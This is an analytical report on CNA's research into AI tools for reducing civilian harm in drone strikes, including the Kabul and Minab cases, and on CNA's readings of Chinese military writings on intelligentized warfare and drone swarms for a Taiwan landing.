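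In an article with Sarah Holewinski, who ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict, Lewis gave limited training for drone operators and analysts as one reason for the result. He did not conclude that drones are inherently dangerous to civilians, and figures from Pakistan support him. Lewis and Vavrichek used two public databases of American drone strikes there and found that about two-thirds of strikes before 2008 killed civilians. From 2010 the share was about 13 or 14 percent. The databases rely on open sources and are surely incomplete, but such a large drop suggests that the way people choose and check targets greatly affects the risk to civilians.

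### From causes to alerts

Lewis and Ilachinski treat AI as a tool for narrow problems, so they began by breaking the causes of civilian harm into more specific problems. Misidentification can mean misreading how a person looks or behaves, or following a fighter's car, losing it without noticing, and attacking a different car. Attackers did not expect most of the collateral damage in the study, often because they had not seen that civilians were there.

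They then listed 26 things a military can do to protect civilians, from shaping the mission to making amends afterward, and set them against 33 kinds of AI in a table. They marked a box wherever they thought a kind of AI could help, which came to roughly 190 of the 858 boxes. They took this as a sign of AI's "enormous" potential. But every mark was the judgment of two well-informed people, so the table doesn't show how well AI would work.

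Their four suggested starting points are more concrete:

| How civilians come to harm | What the software would look for |
|---|---|
| Someone enters the target area just before an attack | New people or vehicles near the target |
| Conditions change after planners have estimated the risk | Differences between the planners' images and newer ones |
| Surveillance slips from a fighter's vehicle to a civilian's | Signs that it is no longer the same vehicle |
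| A crew overlooks a hospital or another protected site | A red cross, a red crescent or a similar symbol |

Drone crews preparing to fire often zoom in on the target and lose sight of anyone approaching from the side. The proposed alert software would keep scanning the surrounding area, using object recognition like that of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video, and would alert the crew if a person or vehicle appeared. The crew would look again, and the commander could wait, call off the attack or go ahead. Lewis and Ilachinski also raise the possibility of an automatic pause.

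The alert would have to come early, because in the cases studied, by the time an operator noticed the newcomer it was too late to stop the attack or steer the weapon away. The software would also need a wider picture than the one on the operator's screen. Crews in Afghanistan had remedied the problem without AI by switching to a wider view before deciding to fire. Any fair test should compare the software with that practice.

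The alerts are meant to encourage "tactical patience," or taking time to check when the situation allows. In one of CNA's examples, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire immediately, so they flew around for another look and saw that the two were children.

Lewis and Ilachinski name only one field test of any of their proposals, the Australian military's experiments on recognizing protected symbols. They say the experiments showed the idea was useful, but they give no figures. As of early 2022, they knew of no military that was choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians. CNA continued the work in *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, which sorts more than 2,000 incidents into 12 pathways to harm. The report explains in more detail how harm occurs but does not test a way to reduce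 it.

### A strike in Kabul

Lewis and Ilachinski examined a recent drone strike rather than running a trial. On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, the US military destroyed a car it believed was carrying a suicide bomber. The driver worked for an aid organization, and the strike killed ten civilians, most of them children.

The commanders believed that the driver was about to attack a crowded airport, so they might have gone ahead with the strike even if an alert had drawn their attention to the family in the courtyard where the car had stopped. A better record of civilian life in the city could have corrected that belief. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organization's office that day. The military routinely noted visits to places it linked with the enemy, but had no similar process for places that suggested a person was harmless. A database of aid offices, schools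 and clinics would have supplied the missing evidence, and it would not have to involve much AI.

Lewis and Ilachinski call this exercise a validating step for their findings. It shows that their list covers the mistakes made in Kabul, but not whether the tools would have worked in the hours available. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick the right tool.

### New mistakes and more strikes

An alert system also makes errors. Suppose that civilians enter the target area in 5 of every 100 attacks, and that the software detects them in 90 percent of those attacks but gives a false alarm in 20 percent of the others. (These numbers are invented, since Lewis and Ilachinski give no error rates.) It would then raise 23 or 24 alarms, only four or five of them real. Crews might learn to ignore the alarms. Or they might treat the lack of an alarm as proof that the area was clear, much as people in the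 Georgia Tech experiment trusted a faulty robot.

Lewis and Ilachinski accept that some risk will always remain, and they present the symbol detector as a backup to the crew's own checks. They warn that it may miss a weathered red cross, and that an enemy may paint one on a building to deter attack. In November 2018, Lewis replied more broadly that people err too and that using "both human and machine strengths" would produce the most humane results, according to CNA's *Larry Lewis*. A year later he complained that the Pentagon had done little about its promise to use AI to make war safer.

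Geographical Imaginations raises a deeper objection to Lewis's earlier call for better cameras and night-vision equipment, which is that soldiers may see clearly and still misunderstand what they see. The crew watching Uruzgan had hours of video but interpreted ordinary behavior as hostile. Software that finds more people in the video would not correct this error, and could make it worse by labeling them as threats. The objection applies less to an alert that one car has been swapped for another, or to a map of aid offices, because these give the crew a reason to doubt their interpretation.

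Making attacks safer may also lead to more of them. Ann Rogers, in an essay on Israel's 2014 war in Gaza quoted by Geographical Imaginations, argued that armed forces are more likely to use drones because drones are accurate and pose little risk to the side that flies them. The same could happen with AI. If software halved the risk in each attack and commanders attacked three times as often, civilian casualties would rise by half. Lewis and Ilachinski's proposals address the risk in each attack and would not prevent this. CNA's practice of monitoring both the number of casualties and the rate per operation would at least reveal it. Lewis has raised concerns about volume in other settings, warning in November 2018 that international forces in Afghanistan were destroying 60 buildings a month, though they often could not be sure who was inside.

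### American policy since 2016

President Obama's executive order of July 1, 2016 turned several lessons from Afghanistan into national policy. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, it directed agencies to train their people to protect civilians, investigate casualties, acknowledge responsibility and keep in touch with aid groups in war zones. It also required the government to publish a yearly count of deaths from counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. CNA credits Lewis with writing the order, but Lewis and Ilachinski mention only CNA's work in drafting two of its sections. The narrower account is more likely to be right because it is more specific and comes from Lewis's own research.

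The first Trump administration dropped the yearly count in March 2019. Lewis cared more about whether the military was learning from its mistakes. That month, he told the Washington Post that the risk to civilians had grown during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa without any adjustment by the military.

After the Kabul strike brought the issue back, Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, ordered a new plan in January 2022. The Department of Defense released its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* that August. The Washington Times (2022) reported that it required commanders to consider how their attacks might affect civilians. The plan gives a military reason as well as a moral one for protecting civilians: harming them can turn battlefield successes into strategic failure. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen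 and colleagues, 2024), a study requested by the Pentagon, examines how to apply the plan to a much bigger war than those in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In early 2025 the Pentagon, by then under Pete Hegseth, moved to close the offices that carried out the plan, although Congress had written one of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law. Interest in the software continued. Burgos-Herrera, whose team is building tools for targeting officers, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that humans should still choose the targets. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict agreed, and thought AI could help militaries better protect civilians.

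### The school in Minab

AI-assisted targeting was used on a much larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that the Maven system, now run by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

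Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26, so these causes are unconfirmed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

If the press accounts are right, Lewis and Ilachinski had described part of the problem four years earlier. They warned that a building's use can change after it enters a targeting database, such as when a warehouse becomes a religious center. Their proposal to compare old images with new ones addresses that kind of error, as would an up-to-date map of schools. But people could ignore an alert too, as officials say they ignored the warnings they had. At a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, commanders also have little time for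 the second look that CNA's proposals depend on.

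## What has CNA found about AI in the Chinese military?

CNA has found that Chinese military writers expect robots to do much of the fighting in future wars, and that Chinese researchers are developing drone swarms with an invasion of Taiwan in mind. It bases these findings on what China's armed forces (the People's Liberation Army, or PLA) and their suppliers publish in Chinese. Specialists collect a military's newspapers and journals, look for ideas that recur or suddenly change, and infer its plans. This method works well for learning what the PLA wants and argues about, but poorly for judging what its units can do. CNA's best-known success with the method was in studying the Soviet navy.

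### The Soviet submarines

In the 1960s US naval intelligence assumed that in another world war Soviet submarines would attack shipping in the Atlantic, as German submarines had done twice. By 1970 CNA's analysts were reporting that this mission had a low priority for the Soviets. Dismukes (2018), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tells what they found next. (He managed the analysts, so he is hardly neutral.)

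In 1972 and 1973 the Soviet navy's monthly journal ran 11 articles under the name of the navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov. James McConnell, a CNA analyst who read Russian, noticed that one passage praised Admiral Jellicoe, who had kept the British fleet in protected waters off Scotland for most of the First World War. Soviet historians had condemned Jellicoe for 40 years. Because censors checked everything they published, Soviet writers all repeated the same formulas, so a reversal like this was unlikely to be one man's whim. McConnell read it as a veiled statement that the Soviets would hold back their missile submarines as a reserve, to deter nuclear attacks and shape the peace, while the rest of the navy guarded them in "bastions" close to home.

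The Russian wording supported him. Translators use "defense" for both *zashchita* and *oborona*. *Zashchita* meant tasks that the General Staff set for fighting and winning the war, while *oborona* meant defense tasks set by the country's highest political body. The navy's missiles came under *oborona*.

Navy planners thought that no competent navy would hold back in its home waters or announce its war plans in a magazine. Naval intelligence was also gaining much better secret sources in these years, including intercepted signals and underwater sound, according to *Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*. This may help explain its lack of interest in published sources. Secret intercepts then confirmed CNA's theory, and the Navy rewrote its war plans accordingly. Dismukes dates the confirmation to 1980, while CNA's *Understanding an Adversary's Strategic Calculus* (2013)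 puts the breakthroughs in the late 1970s.

CNA's victory was less complete than Dismukes makes it sound. Huckabey (2018) argues that the analysts who saw the Soviet navy as mainly offensive could also claim they had been right. Evidence outside the texts also supported McConnell's reading. The Soviets had never held a large exercise against Atlantic shipping, and half the standard torpedoes on their diesel submarines were for attacking other submarines. In CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, Dismukes adds that the first submarine suited to the reserve entered service in 1973, just as the articles were appearing.

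### The China group

David Finkelstein built CNA's China and Indo-Pacific Security Affairs Division and led it for almost two decades. CNA's *David Finkelstein, Ph.D* now lists him as Distinguished Research Fellow, a new post, and names no successor at the division. The change may be recent, because a US Army War College photo caption, DVIDS's *David Finkelstein delivers keynote address at 2026 PLA Conference at USAHEC* (2026), still called him the division's director in March 2026.

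Maryanne Kivlehan-Wise directs the China Studies program within the division and approved both of its main public studies of AI and drones. According to her biography on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's website, *Maryanne Kivlehan-Wise* (USCC, 2024), she has more than ten years of experience directing projects and research on Chinese military and strategic issues.

### Intelligentized warfare

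On October 18, 2017, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization." For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) searched Chinese media for that phrase and for "intelligent warfare," their translation of the PLA's term for intelligentized warfare. They found 52 articles from the three years after Xi's speech and sorted their contents by theme. The *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, published 69 percent of the articles. Writers from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top institute for military research, produced over a quarter.

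Few of the writers define intelligentized warfare, but most treat it as a third stage. Mechanized war replaced human strength with machines, and "informatized" war linked the machines through networks. In intelligentized war, software takes over some of the thinking, which makes data, algorithms and computing power the main resources.

The writers expect uncrewed systems to become the main combat force. Thousands of cheap drones could exhaust an enemy's expensive defenses. Other robots could hide near a target or a shipping chokepoint, perhaps in the deep sea, and wait for the order to attack. Command software could cut the time for some decisions from seconds to milliseconds. The PLA could also feed an enemy false data, so that its commanders and their software misjudge the battle. The writers consider this part of cognitive warfare, the effort to win by influencing what an enemy believes.

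Some of them conclude that such speed will give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a war. This omission is worrying because a side that fears a sudden attack has less time to check whether one has really begun.

Most of the writers want people to decide when to start fighting, what the plan is and when to stop. Several cite the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. They agree much less about individual attacks. One wants commanders at every level to make the decisions and issue the orders themselves. Two others would have people choose targets and missions, then leave the weapons to scout, strike and assess the damage. A minority expects war to become too fast for people, and one writer cites the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo program over the Go champion Lee Sedol.

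China's diplomatic position would allow almost all of this. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, its diplomats supported banning only weapons that operate without any human control.

The writers also admit that AI has weaknesses. It depends on electricity, networks and command centers, which an enemy can attack. Corrupted data or a good disguise can fool it. Two writers thought that a system able to master Go would still struggle in battle, where information is incomplete and the enemy may try something new. They wrote this before today's general-purpose models existed, and PLA writers may now describe the problem differently. Eleven of the articles raise ethical problems, such as machines that can't tell civilians from soldiers, operators who grow numb to killing, and confusion over who is to blame.

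Not all of the writers are reliable about technology. One, citing unnamed media reports, claimed that American forces used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that their sources are not research publications and may not reflect what the PLA is building.

### Drone swarms and Taiwan

A later study, *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), uses more technical sources, mostly from 2019 to 2024, including PLA professional journals and the research journals of China's arms industry. Its central finding is that the PLA is developing swarms of drones that coordinate with little or no human direction, partly to solve the problem of landing an army on Taiwan.

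The fullest plan comes from a 2020 article by researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, who gave swarms work in every phase of a landing:

| Phase | Jobs for the swarms |
|---|---|
| Crossing the sea | Watch enemy positions and sea conditions around the fleet; deliver medicine, food and special equipment |
| Landing | Lure radars away from the main force; jam air defenses; attack hidden strongpoints |
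| Moving inland | Clear obstacles; find targets for long-range weapons; lead the most dangerous attacks |

The researchers described Chinese work on swarms as still theoretical. But that year a state-owned electronics company reported a test with a vehicle that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones at a time, and in 2021 state television described a launcher for up to 200. In July 2021, state television also showed an army brigade sending small drones ahead of troops in an island-landing exercise. According to a Chinese arms magazine, some of the drones scouted, some jammed and some made suicide attacks. The exercise is stronger evidence than theoretical writing, but state television did not say how many drones took part.

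In 2024, PLA engineer Chen Huijie and three colleagues simulated a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only uncrewed weapons. Large drones searched from high altitude, smaller ones covered the gaps from below, and strike drones and radar-hunting missiles attacked. Adding more or better drones did not always improve the result, but a large and varied enough force could suppress the island's defenders and keep outside help away. That result depends heavily on how well the simulated defenders fight.

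People still have a role in these plans. In one design for a landing, a command ship collects information from helicopters, ships and drones and directs them. Wu Minwen, a senior colonel who teaches at the defense technology university, expects crewed and uncrewed forces to fight together, with algorithms handling more information than a human operator could. Specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote in 2024 that uncrewed equipment was not ready to replace most soldiers. But Ditter reports little about who would approve an attack, so his study can't show whether the PLA will keep the human control that most of its newspaper writers favored.

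Communications are the problem that comes up most. One Chinese article concedes that a swarm may become "limited or even useless" if an enemy blocks its signals. Wu fears that an opponent could work out the algorithms, and he wants different encryption for different parts of a swarm. An article on the war in Ukraine says that larger drones are easy targets without electronic protection, and that armed forces struggle to fit small and medium drones into their existing systems. It calls for regular PLA drills in attacking with drones and defending against them.

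Chinese researchers also worry about drone swarms attacking their own forces. One 2024 proposal for defending against a swarm would start more than 200 kilometers out, with long-range artillery firing at the swarm's launchers. Jamming and air-defense missiles would follow, then lasers, microwave weapons and guns. The defenders would add smoke and decoys within the last five kilometers. Chinese naval researchers have estimated how far away a ship's laser could damage a drone, but this too was a computer simulation.

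CNA has published little else on the subject recently. CNA (2026) lists highlights of its public work from October 2025 to March 2026, and Ditter's study is the only item on the list about Chinese military AI or drones.

### Checking the readings

McConnell's problem was easier in one respect. Gorshkov commanded his navy and wrote about submarines that already existed, so the question was how he would use them. The Chinese authors CNA studies are mostly officers, academics and engineers, and many of the weapons they discuss are unfinished. They also disagree in public, which suggests a real debate but makes a plan harder to infer. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) likewise found that the PLA had not adopted a definition of intelligentization and that the writings were not authoritative.

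Some of the writings may be meant to impress or mislead. Dismukes regretted that CNA had not studied disinformation systematically in the Soviet case, and neither Ditter nor Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe a way to detect it. Exaggeration is sometimes easy to spot. In 2019 the *People's Daily* claimed that American simulations had shown that the US Navy's Aegis defense system could not deal with drone swarms. A Chinese technical journal later gave figures from one set of American simulations, in which an average of 2.8 out of eight drones got through. The defenses therefore stopped about two-thirds of them, although even one hit could be serious.

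Commercial interest is another reason for doubt. A state-owned arms maker sponsors the magazine that called China's progress on swarms "quite encouraging" compared with America's. Ditter also cites a financial report on a Chinese drone company that forecast a 67 percent rise in military drone spending, from 6 billion yuan to 10 billion. The forecast assumed that China spends about the same share of its defense budget on drones as the United States does, so it is weak evidence of what the PLA bought. Admissions of weakness deserve more trust than boasts, though researchers who want funding have a reason to stress weaknesses too.

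Purchasing records are stronger evidence than newspaper articles because they show that the PLA agreed to pay for a product, though they don't prove that the product works. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) used these records to study how the PLA was adopting AI, and found it buying systems for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, maintenance and information warfare. This broadly matches what Pollpeter and Kerrigan read, although maintenance is a more mundane use than most of those in the newspapers.

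The Pentagon agreed with CNA on the PLA's aims. Its 2021 report on Chinese military power, summarized in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DOD's 2021 China Military Power Report*, listed swarms that wear down an enemy and "cognitive control operations" among the PLA's ideas for intelligentized war. RAND (2026) reviewed PLA publications and statements up to mid-2025 and also described intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities. But RAND used the same kind of sources as CNA, so its agreement mainly confirms that CNA read its sources correctly.

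Other researchers have found similar obstacles. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that Chinese experts worry about military data, advanced sensors, communications in a major war and whether they can trust AI systems. They also doubt the PLA's testing standards, a concern that the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied did not emphasize. If those doubts are justified, even Chinese commanders may not know how well their AI works. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute agrees with Ditter that the PLA is keen on swarms. But its *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming* also observes that even slight hints of swarms in PLA units attract considerable attention in the Western media.

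CNA's Russia specialists can compare Russian military writings with the war in Ukraine. CNA credits Dmitry Gorenburg, who joined in 2000, with building the group. For a recent study of Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus, CNA analysts compared Russian defense periodicals with satellite images of military sites. The war allows a similar check on writings about drones. One Chinese author quoted by Ditter judged that Russia lacked high-altitude reconnaissance drones, that its attack drones flew too low and carried too little, and that its air defenses were unprepared for Ukraine's drones. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody can yet compare the PLA's writings with how it fights.
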